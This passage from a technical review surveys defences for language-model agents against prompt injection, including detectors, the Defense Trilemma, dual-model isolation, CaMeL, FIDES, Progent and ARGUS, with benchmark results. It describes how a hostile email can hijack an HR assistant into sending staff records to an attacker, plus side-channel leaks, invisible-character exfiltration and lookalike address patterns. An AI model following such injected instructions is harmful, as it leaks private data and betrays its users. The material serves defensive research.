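An analyst who spent two minutes on each of the roughly 10,000 alarms would need more than 300 hours to find nine or ten attacks. A detector that caught every attack would find only half an attack more, on average, and would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one in 100,000 harmless documents.

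Ten in a million is about the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. The rate may be higher in a mailbox that an attacker is targeting. If one document in 1,000 were malicious, about 9% of the alarms would be real. The 95% detection rate would also be too high if the attacker had adapted the text to the detector.

Adding a second, more careful check reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In auto mode, the second check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on the synthetic attempts to send data out.

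False alarms matter less if nobody has to investigate them. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, auto mode would block 4,000 out of a million harmless calls, but usually the only consequence is that the agent has to try again. Because harmless calls are blocked too, the number of blocked calls is poor evidence that the detector is stopping attacks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a blocked action and takes this as a sign that the classifier is working. But at a 0.4% false-positive rate, about 10% of sessions with 25 harmless calls would include at least one block even if they contained no dangerous actions.

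### Recognising a lie without the context

In March 2026, OpenAI argued that filtering incoming text has a more basic problem than its error rate, because the most effective injections have come to resemble the deception criminals use on people. The restructuring email, for example, relied on false claims about a compliance system. To catch such an injection, a filter has to recognise a lie, often without the information needed to check it. An HR officer can ask a colleague whether the system exists, but a filter may have only the email.

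OpenAI says that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, though it gives no detection rates. It concludes that developers should design systems so that a successful deception does little damage.

The argument is convincing for classifiers that assess a message in isolation. It is weaker against classifiers that examine actions, because they can flag that the user never asked to send anyone's details to the compliance system, whether or not that system exists. OpenAI itself uses a check of this kind in ChatGPT to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. The lie is also a problem for action classifiers when the user's request is broad enough to cover the harmful action.

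A text filter can also be useful even if it misses the best attacks. A classifier that needs little compute can learn to recognise the few templates behind most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Filtering out these injections means fewer attacks reach the model, so it has fewer chances to fail. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer limits refunds and has systems that flag likely phishing emails.

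Stored alarms can also help investigators after an incident. Suppose HR discovers that the assistant leaked a staff record after reading 200 messages. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about two harmless messages, so an investigator could check every alarm in minutes. The detector is far more useful here than in the search through a million documents because the investigator already knows that something happened. But even if none of the 200 messages raised an alarm, one could still contain a well-written injection.

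### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let $X$ be the set of possible prompts and $f(x)$ a score for how far the model's response to $x$ departs from acceptable behaviour. A prompt is safe if $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The defence, which they call a wrapper, is a function $D$ that turns each prompt into another prompt. They want it to have three properties:

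- **Continuity:** similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** $D(x)=x$ for every safe prompt.
- **Completeness:** $f(D(x))<\tau$ for every prompt, so the model's response is always safe.

The theorem states that no wrapper can have all three, on certain assumptions. The score $f$ must be continuous, and some prompts must be safe and others unsafe. The space of prompts must be connected, which means that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. (It must also be Hausdorff, a mild technical condition.)

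For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x)=x$ and $\tau=0.5$. Utility preservation means that $D$ leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged. As $x$ approaches 0.5 from below, $D(x)$ does too, so $D(0.5)=0.5$ because $D$ is continuous. That prompt is not below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete. A wrapper that sent every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 would make all responses safe, but it would not be continuous at 0.5.

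The basic theorem guarantees a failure only at the exact threshold, which does no harm if the model's response there is a polite refusal. Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger result under additional conditions. If the score rises faster on the unsafe side than the wrapper can bring it down, a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe real language models and defences.

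Those assumptions don't fit most detectors. PromptGuard 2 flags text when its score crosses a threshold, and some of that text is harmless, so a system that drops whatever it flags is neither continuous nor utility-preserving. The paper's introduction includes input classifiers among its targets, but its scope statement excludes discrete classifiers and systems that may reject a prompt.

Real prompts also consist of separate tokens, with no continuous path from one prompt to another. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a version of the result for finite sets, in which a complete and utility-preserving wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A wrapper should sometimes do this, because deleting an attacker's paragraph from an email should produce the same text as the wrapper would for an email that never contained the paragraph. Investigators then need a copy of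 the original email, because the rewritten one no longer shows that there was an attack.

The theorem doesn't rule out better training, changes to a model's design, human review or checks on the model's output. A separate experiment supports output checks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its injections over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can more easily catch a known password than a staff record that the model has paraphrased.

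## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Even with training and detectors, the model usually receives the stranger's email in the same input as the user's request. A developer can avoid this by using two models, so that the one choosing the tool calls never reads the email.

### Two models with different rights

In April 2023, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the tool calls and passes material between the models. If an HR officer asks for a summary of her latest message, the work goes like this:

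1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model generates a call that fetches the message and stores it under the name `VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the message but tells the privileged model only that `VAR1` now exists.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`.
5. The controller puts the message into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `VAR2`.
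6. The privileged model generates a command to display `VAR2`, and the controller shows the text to the officer.

The stranger's paragraph can take effect only in step 5. The quarantined model may follow its instructions to open a staff record, but it can't open one, and the privileged model never receives the text containing that request.

Willison makes an exception for answers that software can check, such as one of a fixed set of categories, which the privileged model may see. The quarantined model could therefore sort messages into "leave", "payroll" and "other". The privileged model must still refer to free text only by a variable name, without seeing it, because even a summary of a hostile message can repeat its instructions.

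He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats its purpose. The quarantined model's output can also trick the user, for example into copying a block of encoded text into a website. Text she pastes into her request goes straight to the privileged model.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

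*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes Willison's design among six ways to restrict an agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask which narrower agents can. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

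| Pattern | What it forbids | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Anything that requires reading, including summaries |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results can't add, remove or reorder the planned calls | Tasks where one result determines the next step |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and can pass on only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents and simple answers |
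| Dual model | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Tasks where the planner has to react to what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model composes its answer | Answers that depend on details of the original wording |

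Context minimisation mainly addresses hostile or pasted text in the user's own prompt. If a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount, the chatbot first turns the request into a database query. It then writes its reply from the query's results, without the customer's message in its input.

A fixed plan offers limited protection, because ordinary tools can do harm when an attacker controls their inputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could get it to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Map-reduce would limit the damage by using a separate model for each file and accepting only a yes or no from each, so a hostile file could affect only how that file is handled.

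Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data, so they expect a fixed plan or a dual-model design to reduce utility only slightly in most cases. A harder case is one of their own example requests, in which the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. The plan can still be fixed as reading the email, searching the mailbox and sending a reply, but the sender's text determines what the assistant searches for. A hidden instruction in the email could make the assistant search for more sensitive material and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

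### CaMeL's program, interpreter and policy

Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) described a related flaw in the dual-model design. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The paper proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to address this flaw. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) accepted the criticism and explained how CaMeL works.

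Suppose the HR officer asks her assistant to send Maria in payroll the staff record that she requests in her latest email, at the address she gives there. From this request alone, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language. It could look like this:

```
message = get_latest_email(sender="Maria")
name    = ask_quarantined_model("Whose record does she want?", message)
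address = ask_quarantined_model("Where should it go?", message,
                                output=EmailAddress)
record  = get_staff_record(name)
send_email(recipient=address, body=record)
```

Now suppose Maria has forwarded a message from the stranger that contains an injected instruction. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line:

1. It fetches the email and attaches a capability to it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, explains, this is a tag that records where a value came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers).
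2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which follows the injection and returns the stranger's address. The interpreter would reject a sentence here, because the program asks for an email address, but this is a valid one. It tags the address as derived from the email.
3. It fetches the record, whose permitted readers are the HR and payroll departments.
4. Before it sends anything, it runs the security policy for the mail tool. A policy is a short Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny".
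5. The stranger isn't a permitted reader of the record, so the policy denies the call. A developer can also have the software ask the user at this point.

If the officer had asked only for a summary of her new messages, the program would contain no call to the records tool or the mail tool, and no text in an email could add one.

The tags have to survive when a model combines several texts. If a value $v$ is computed from $v_1,\dots,v_n$, then

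$$\text{Sources}(v)=\bigcup_{i}\text{Sources}(v_i),\qquad \text{Readers}(v)=\bigcap_{i}\text{Readers}(v_i)$$

The result is tagged with the sources of all its inputs, and only people who may read every input may read it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a case in which a quarantined model receives private notes along with a hostile email and drafts a reply. Without tags, an injection can make the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. With tags, the whole draft counts as private because the notes are private. This rule is overcautious, since a draft counts as private even if it contains nothing from the notes.

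Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. No injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Using a smaller, cheaper quarantined model could recover part of that extra cost, because extracting a name from an email is easier than writing a program. The quarantined model could also run on the department's own computers, so the company that supplies the privileged model would never receive the staff records.

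Policies are a bigger burden because someone has to decide who may read each kind of record and keep the rules up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that even he finds such policies hard to think through.

### False content and side channels

CaMeL prevents the stranger from receiving the record, but the injection could still change `name`. Maria would then get the wrong employee's record, and the policy would allow it because she may read all staff records. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar gap in the fixed policy that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's payment tool, where an injection could make the agent set a larger amount. A stricter policy could require the amount to come from the user, but this would block anyone who asked the assistant to pay the amount on a bill.

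Free text is harder to control. The quarantined model can still write a false summary. It can also draft a reply that tells a colleague to approve a payment, or one that contains another injection aimed at the colleague's assistant. In each case the program does what the user asked, but with content the attacker has chosen.

Information can also leak without appearing in any tagged value. Suppose a program sets an answer to "no", changes it to "yes" if a staff record shows that an employee is on sick leave, and then emails the answer to someone outside. If the employee is on leave, the change depends on the record, so the interpreter tags the answer as private and blocks the email. If she isn't, the answer stays "no" and keeps its public tag, so the email goes out and the recipient learns that she is not on leave. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such leaks, finds this type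 of flaw in CaMeL's tracking, because a branch that doesn't run leaves no tag.

It finds a second leak, outside the program. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure, and the tags don't cover this loop. If a failure depends on private data, a retry can reveal something about that data. The CaMeL paper had also demonstrated side channels against its own system.

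The stranger can't easily use these leaks, because he doesn't write the program. He needs the user's request to produce a program with a suitable branch, and he may learn only a single yes or no. That would be little use to someone who wants a whole staff record, but it could be enough for someone who wants to know whether a particular employee is ill.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

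Isolation works best if the user's request contains everything the planner needs. If the HR officer tells the assistant to do whatever Maria asks in her email, the privileged model can't write a useful program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Maria might want a record, a meeting or a correction to a payslip, and each requires different tools. Wang and colleagues classified 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed as unable to support such context-dependent tasks.

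Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that isolation looks better than it should because benchmarks rarely include tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way. They found only 6 such tasks among the 97 in AgentDojo. A defence that failed all six would lose only about six percentage points of utility. CaMeL lost seven, though not necessarily by failing these tasks.

Plans can also fail when a service changes. In an example from *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, an agent calls a service to search for invoices and gets an error message because the service has moved. The message includes the new address, which an ordinary agent would use. An agent with a strictly isolated planner may repeat the failed call indefinitely, because the error message is untrusted text that the planner can't see.

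Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around five kinds of context-dependent task:

| The task requires the agent to | Example | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Call a named tool after reading something | Check a refund, then transfer that amount to savings | Makes the agent pay a bill instead |
| Fill in a detail | Send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner | Adds a false correction to the total |
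| Follow a condition | Transfer money only if the balance is above $5,000 | Supplies false information about the balance |
| Calculate or compare | Find the smallest or largest value before acting | Distorts the comparison |
| Follow delegated instructions | Read a file and do what it says | Adds a command that goes beyond what the user meant |

The benchmark has 200 samples, with ten for each kind of task in each of four settings: banking, travel, an office workspace and Slack. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and had to find the relevant details in tool results that averaged about 280 tokens.

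Wang and colleagues tested eight defences. Four change the prompt by adding delimiters, repeating the user's request, paraphrasing the untrusted text or warning the model about injections. The other four restrict or check what the agent does. Tool Filter decides in advance which tools the task needs, Task Shield checks each action against the user's goal, MELON compares two runs, and Progent enforces rules on tool calls.

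MELON and Progent stopped almost all attacks that switched tools or abused delegated authority. They did much worse against attacks that changed a detail, a condition or a calculation, because the agent still called a permitted tool. The paper describes these results as no significant improvement over an undefended agent. But its summary of the attacks on conditions and calculations seems to give success rates below 50% with defences and above 70% without, which would be a real but inadequate reduction.

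Progent completed fewer than 30% of tasks even without an attack. It took 79% as long as the undefended agent, mostly because it refused early. Task Shield took more than three times as long. Changes to the prompt had low overhead but did little to stop attacks.

AgentPI doesn't directly measure the designs that Wang and colleagues criticise most sharply, because none of the eight defences isolates the planner as CaMeL does. CaMeL's mechanism suggests mixed results. It should stop an attack that switches tools, because the program is already fixed. It could include a condition in the program and let the interpreter do the calculation, but a false balance or total would still produce the wrong payment unless a policy blocked it. It couldn't follow instructions in a file unless the user had described them in the request.

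### CaMeL on open-ended tasks

AgentDyn did test CaMeL. It has 60 tasks that cover online shopping, GitHub and everyday activities such as managing email and paying bills. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Every task requires the agent to change its plan. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, so a defence that discards all outside instructions will fail.

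Li and colleagues combined the tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, some of the results were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
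| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign (its own 70-billion-parameter model) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed nothing with the other three models in the main comparison, so the zero in its last column is not evidence of security. Like CaMeL, DRIFT makes a plan from the user's prompt, but it has a second component that can approve departures from the plan. DRIFT recovered some of the lost utility.

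These results exaggerate the problem for most users, because Li and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that an agent can plan in advance. Every task in AgentDyn needs replanning, compared with almost none in AgentDojo, and neither benchmark measures how common such tasks are in an HR department. Li and colleagues also told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation. Without that instruction, the agents often stopped to ask, which a real user might not have minded.

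SecAlign, which relies only on training, looks like the best compromise in the table, but the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues broke the same kind of SecAlign model almost every time. AgentDyn's standard attack is a fixed template that wraps the injected instruction in an "important" message, and Li and colleagues admit that their attacks are weak against the newest models.

CaMeL hasn't faced an equally thorough adaptive test either. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the published results for CaMeL and similar systems come from attacks chosen in advance, the same kind of evidence that once made in-band defences look strong. But CaMeL also protects the plan by design, because untrusted text never enters the privileged model's input, so rewording that text can't change the program. An adaptive attacker would have to exploit the extracted values, the side channels or a mistake in the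 policies.

### Letting the plan change

Several designs from 2026 try to recover the lost tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, expects the loss of utility to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. A better planner could prepare for more eventualities, such as a service that has moved, but not for an arbitrary request in an email it isn't allowed to read.

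The privileged model can also plan one step at a time. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares this approach with CaMeL's complete program. In the step-by-step version, the privileged model chooses each action based on a history that contains only information considered safe. The HR assistant could work this way if the quarantined model reported only whether Maria wanted a record, a meeting or a correction. An injection could still make the quarantined model report the wrong request, but it couldn't add a request outside those three.

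*PlanGuard* (2026) uses an isolated planner to check an ordinary agent. The agent reads everything and proposes actions, while the planner derives the expected actions from the user's request alone. If the actions differ, another model decides whether the difference is legitimate. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can still hijack details that depend on context, because the planner cannot determine the correct ones.

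*Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that general-purpose agents have to revise both their plans and their policies as they work. The main difficulty is then making these revisions secure, since the reason for a revision often comes from untrusted text.

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, give up isolation altogether. Their agent may read untrusted text and act on it, but a separate auditor checks the evidence for every action that changes something. If the HR officer asked the assistant to do what Maria's email requests, the auditor would work as follows:

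1. From the officer's request, it derives limits that no later text may change.
2. It divides the email into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing trustworthy supports, such as a reference to a compliance policy that the agent never looked up.
3. When the agent proposes to send a record, the auditor traces the recipient and the content back to the passages they came from.
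4. If any of them came from an anomalous passage, it checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the action.
5. It allows the action only if the evidence is sufficient and the action stays within the officer's request. Otherwise it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint for another attempt.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on a new benchmark, AgentLure, because Wang and colleagues had not released AgentPI. AgentLure has 40 context-dependent tasks, each with eight attacks written to fit the task. In one example, a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the attacker uses a note in the bill to request the same amount again as a service charge.

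| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| ACE, which plans from the user's prompt | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

ARGUS used 24% more tokens than the undefended agent, a much smaller overhead than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. Without an attack, it completed 35 of the 40 tasks, two fewer than the undefended agent and three more than ACE or DRIFT. Under attack, it usually kept the attacker from succeeding but completed only about a third of the user's tasks, slightly fewer than the undefended agent.

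The auditor's components are also language models that read the attacker's text, so ARGUS is an in-band defence and lacks CaMeL's guarantee for the plan. Most of its protection comes from labelling passages. When Weng and colleagues removed the labelling step and treated all text as benign, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%, almost as high as with no defence.

In a further test, of adaptive attacks, the people who had written the original attacks received ARGUS's full design and a record of how it had handled each attack, then rewrote their texts to get past it. The overall attack success rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%, but for attacks passed from one agent to another it rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. Each rewritten attack ran only once in the reported test, whereas Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers could revise their texts many times.

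## Checking tool calls against labels and rules

In ARGUS, language models that read the attacker's text decide whether to allow each action. Ordinary software can make that decision instead if it has something definite to check, such as a label on the data or a list of permitted calls. Even if the HR department's assistant tried to follow the instruction in the stranger's email, the software could then stop it from sending the record.

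### The reference monitor

Security engineers call this kind of component a reference monitor, a term that goes back to J. P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. The monitor checks every use of a protected resource against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues apply Anderson's three requirements to agents.

First, the system must always invoke the monitor. If the HR assistant can send mail through a command line as well as through the mail tool, it can bypass a check that exists only in the mail tool. Second, the monitor must be tamper-proof, so an agent must not be able to edit its own policy file. Third, the monitor must be small enough for people to verify. A short program that compares an address with a list meets this requirement, but a language model with billions of parameters does not.

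A monitor that meets all three requirements enforces its policy exactly as written, so it will not block an action that the policy wrongly permits.

### One rule for trust and one for secrecy

One type of policy works on provenance labels, tags that record where data came from and how far the system may trust it. The integrity rule derives from a model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. Let $t(x)$ be the trust level of a piece of data, with 0 for untrusted and 1 for trusted. If a model or tool computes $y$ from $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the result takes the lowest level of its inputs:

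$$t(y)=\min_i\, t(x_i)$$

A summary of 19 messages from colleagues and one from a stranger is therefore untrusted. Each consequential action $a$, such as sending mail, also has a minimum level $m(a)$. The monitor allows a call with arguments $v_1,\dots,v_k$ only if

$$\min\big(t(\text{call}),\,t(v_1),\dots,t(v_k)\big)\ \ge\ m(a)$$

Here $t(\text{call})$ is the trust level of everything in the model's input when it generated the call. The first formula tracks contamination, and the second prevents contaminated data from causing an important action.

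The confidentiality rule concerns who may read the data. As in CaMeL, a result keeps only the readers that all its inputs have in common. A message with content $y$ may go to a set of recipients $C$ only if

$$C\subseteq \text{Readers}(y)$$

This rule doesn't stop an injection from hijacking the assistant, but it limits what the hijacked assistant can leak. It would still let the assistant delete the mailbox, since a deletion sends nothing to anyone, but the integrity rule would block the deletion.

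### The stranger's email in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that enforces both rules. Small programs around the tools label the results, and the software combines the labels as the agent works.

Suppose the HR officer asks for a summary of her latest message, which is the stranger's. The labels would develop like this if the model read the message directly:

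| What happens | Trust level | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer makes her request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The mail tool returns the stranger's email | Untrusted | The stranger and the officer |
| The model reads it, so the whole conversation takes on its label | Untrusted | The stranger and the officer |
| The hijacked model fetches a staff record | Untrusted | The officer |
| The model generates a call to email the record to the stranger | Untrusted | The officer |

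The record comes from the company's own database, but it becomes untrusted because the stranger's text determined which record the assistant fetched. The whole HR department may read the record, but only the officer may read both the record and the email.

Before the mail tool runs, the software checks the last row. The stranger isn't a permitted reader and the call is untrusted, so it would break both rules. FIDES blocks the call and tells the model, which can still write the summary.

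FIDES usually avoids this situation by hiding the email from the main model. When a tool result would lower the conversation's trust level, the software stores it under a variable name and shows the main model only the name. A quarantined model then writes the summary, as in Willison's dual-model design. Unlike that design, FIDES hides only the fields that would change the label. The main model can also request to open a variable, but opening it lowers the trust level from then on.

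### When labels spread until work stops

In an agent without such variables, a single untrusted message restricts everything that follows. Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack:

| Setting | No rules | Rules, no variables | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
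| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the rules let many of its tools run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often handled the variables clumsily.

The rules provided the security. AgentDojo's standard attack produced 152 real injections against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, it produced none against any agent in the test, including the one without variables. FIDES's variables mainly let the agent complete some of the tasks that the rules would otherwise block.

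Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also has to obey the rules, or 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Compared with an agent free of rules, average task completion over the four settings falls from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o, and from 84% to 61% with o1.

In many of the banking failures, the software worked as intended. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, reading the file lowered the conversation's trust level, and the software then refused the payment. In other cases, the model lowered the trust level by looking up information it didn't need.

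To do more of this work, a system needs a safe way to raise the trust level of data. FIDES does this by limiting how much information the data can convey. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her mail, the quarantined model answers only yes or no when asked whether there is one. As in Willison's design, the planning model may see this restricted answer, and a policy can accept it as a basis for action, while free text stays untrusted.

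An attacker can still make the answer wrong. This does little harm if the result is an unwanted calendar entry, but if the question is whether an email authorises the release of a staff record, the email's sender can decide whether the record is released. Small answers can also be combined, and ten yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 1,024 cases. Costa and colleagues tested a version without the software that forces answers into the required format, so their results provide little evidence of how safe this method is.

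More precise labels could also help. Costa and colleagues cite a method that finds which messages influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still treats this as an open research problem, because a language model mixes all its inputs.

The tested policy for outgoing mail relaxes the rules in another way. A message may go to someone who isn't a permitted reader if the call itself is trusted, on the assumption that the user intended it. The officer can therefore send a record to an outside payroll firm. But the policy ignores the trust level of the call's arguments. If she asks the assistant to use an address given in an email, the quarantined model might return the stranger's address, and the policy would let the record go to him. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that requires a trusted recipient,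 which would close this gap but also block a genuine address from the same email.

### Who assigns the labels

These checks all depend on correct initial labels. Some are easy to assign. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although one of them may since have shared it more widely. A staff record is harder to label because its fields may have different sources, such as the payroll department for the salary and the employee for the notes.

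For their test, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the rules without labelling errors, because no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. An HR department doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, so it could label some of them wrongly.

Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specifies how labels are assigned. They warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would make labels spread even faster.

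A possible shortcut is to run a detector on each document and label it trusted if the detector finds no injection. Costa and colleagues mention this option but caution that it can weaken the guarantee. If the detector missed an injection in an email, that email would have the same authority as the officer's request, because the monitor applies its rules to the label even when the label is wrong.

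### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, avoid labels altogether. Their monitor checks the name of the tool and its arguments against a list of rules. If the HR officer has asked the assistant to send something to Maria in payroll, the list could include this rule, written here in simplified form:

```
allow send_email
  when { recipient == "maria@company.example" }
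  fallback return "This task allows mail to Maria only."
```

For each call, the software collects the rules for that tool. It checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches no rule. An email to the stranger matches no rule, so it isn't sent. The agent receives a message with the reason and can continue with the task. A developer can also make the software stop the agent or ask the user.

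Conditions can compare numbers, check the length of a list or match patterns in text, and small mistakes in a pattern matter. A rule that accepts any address containing "company.example" would also accept one at "company.example.attacker.example", which belongs to someone else.

The rule above also doesn't restrict the body of the email. Progent doesn't record where an argument came from, so Maria could still get the wrong employee's record, as with CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues suggest a monitor that checks provenance as well as arguments, but they don't know whether this is possible without access to the model. Tool calls and their results alone don't show how the model turned an untrusted sentence into an argument.

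Developers can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code. Users can instead run it as a proxy, a separate program that sits between an existing agent and its tools. The proxy is easier to install, but if the agent has built-in tools, the proxy doesn't cover them and so fails Anderson's first requirement.

### Who writes the policy

Nobody can write rules by hand for every request an HR officer might make. Progent therefore has a language model write them:

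1. Before the agent starts, the model derives a first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It has read no untrusted text at this point.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the result could require new rules. It makes this decision without reading the result.
3. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. Ordinary software compares the new policy with the old one.
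5. If the new policy permits nothing extra, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

For the comparison, let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

The software uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that $P'$ would allow and $P$ would block. If no such call exists, the update is safe to apply. The agent's permissions therefore cannot expand unless someone approves the change.

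This guarantee concerns the policy's size, not its purpose. If the officer tells the assistant to do whatever Maria asks in her email, the first policy might allow the assistant only to read that email. Maria's request for a record and the stranger's request in a message she forwarded then both lead to an expansion of the policy. The solver correctly flags both expansions, but it can't determine which one the officer would want.

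Whoever handles approvals has to make that decision. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Progent still reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, with little change in utility. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions like those of legitimate ones.

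Since every expansion went through, the solver's guarantee gave no protection in these tests. The results reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and how reliably the software enforced them. The first policy, without updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from rules the model wrote before it had read any hostile text. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

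Only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions. That figure probably makes Progent look better than it is, because few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan. Li and colleagues found that Progent lost much of its usefulness on AgentDyn, where every task requires a change of plan. They say this is because accurate permissions are harder to assign over larger sets of tools. AgentDyn averages about 33 tools per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

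*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes pairing policy generation with formal verification, so that a policy provably enforces the intended constraints. This would catch the faulty address pattern if someone had stated exactly which addresses were acceptable. But stating a person's intention that exactly is the difficult step, and a proof can't show that the statement captures what the officer meant.

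An organisation can limit the damage from a badly written policy by adding fixed rules. Progent applies these before the rules for the current task, which can't override them. The HR department could forbid sending staff records to anyone outside the organisation except the payroll firm, and a hasty approval during one task wouldn't lift that ban. A person can check a handful of fixed rules, but could hardly check a new policy at every step.

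### Attacks adapted to the rules

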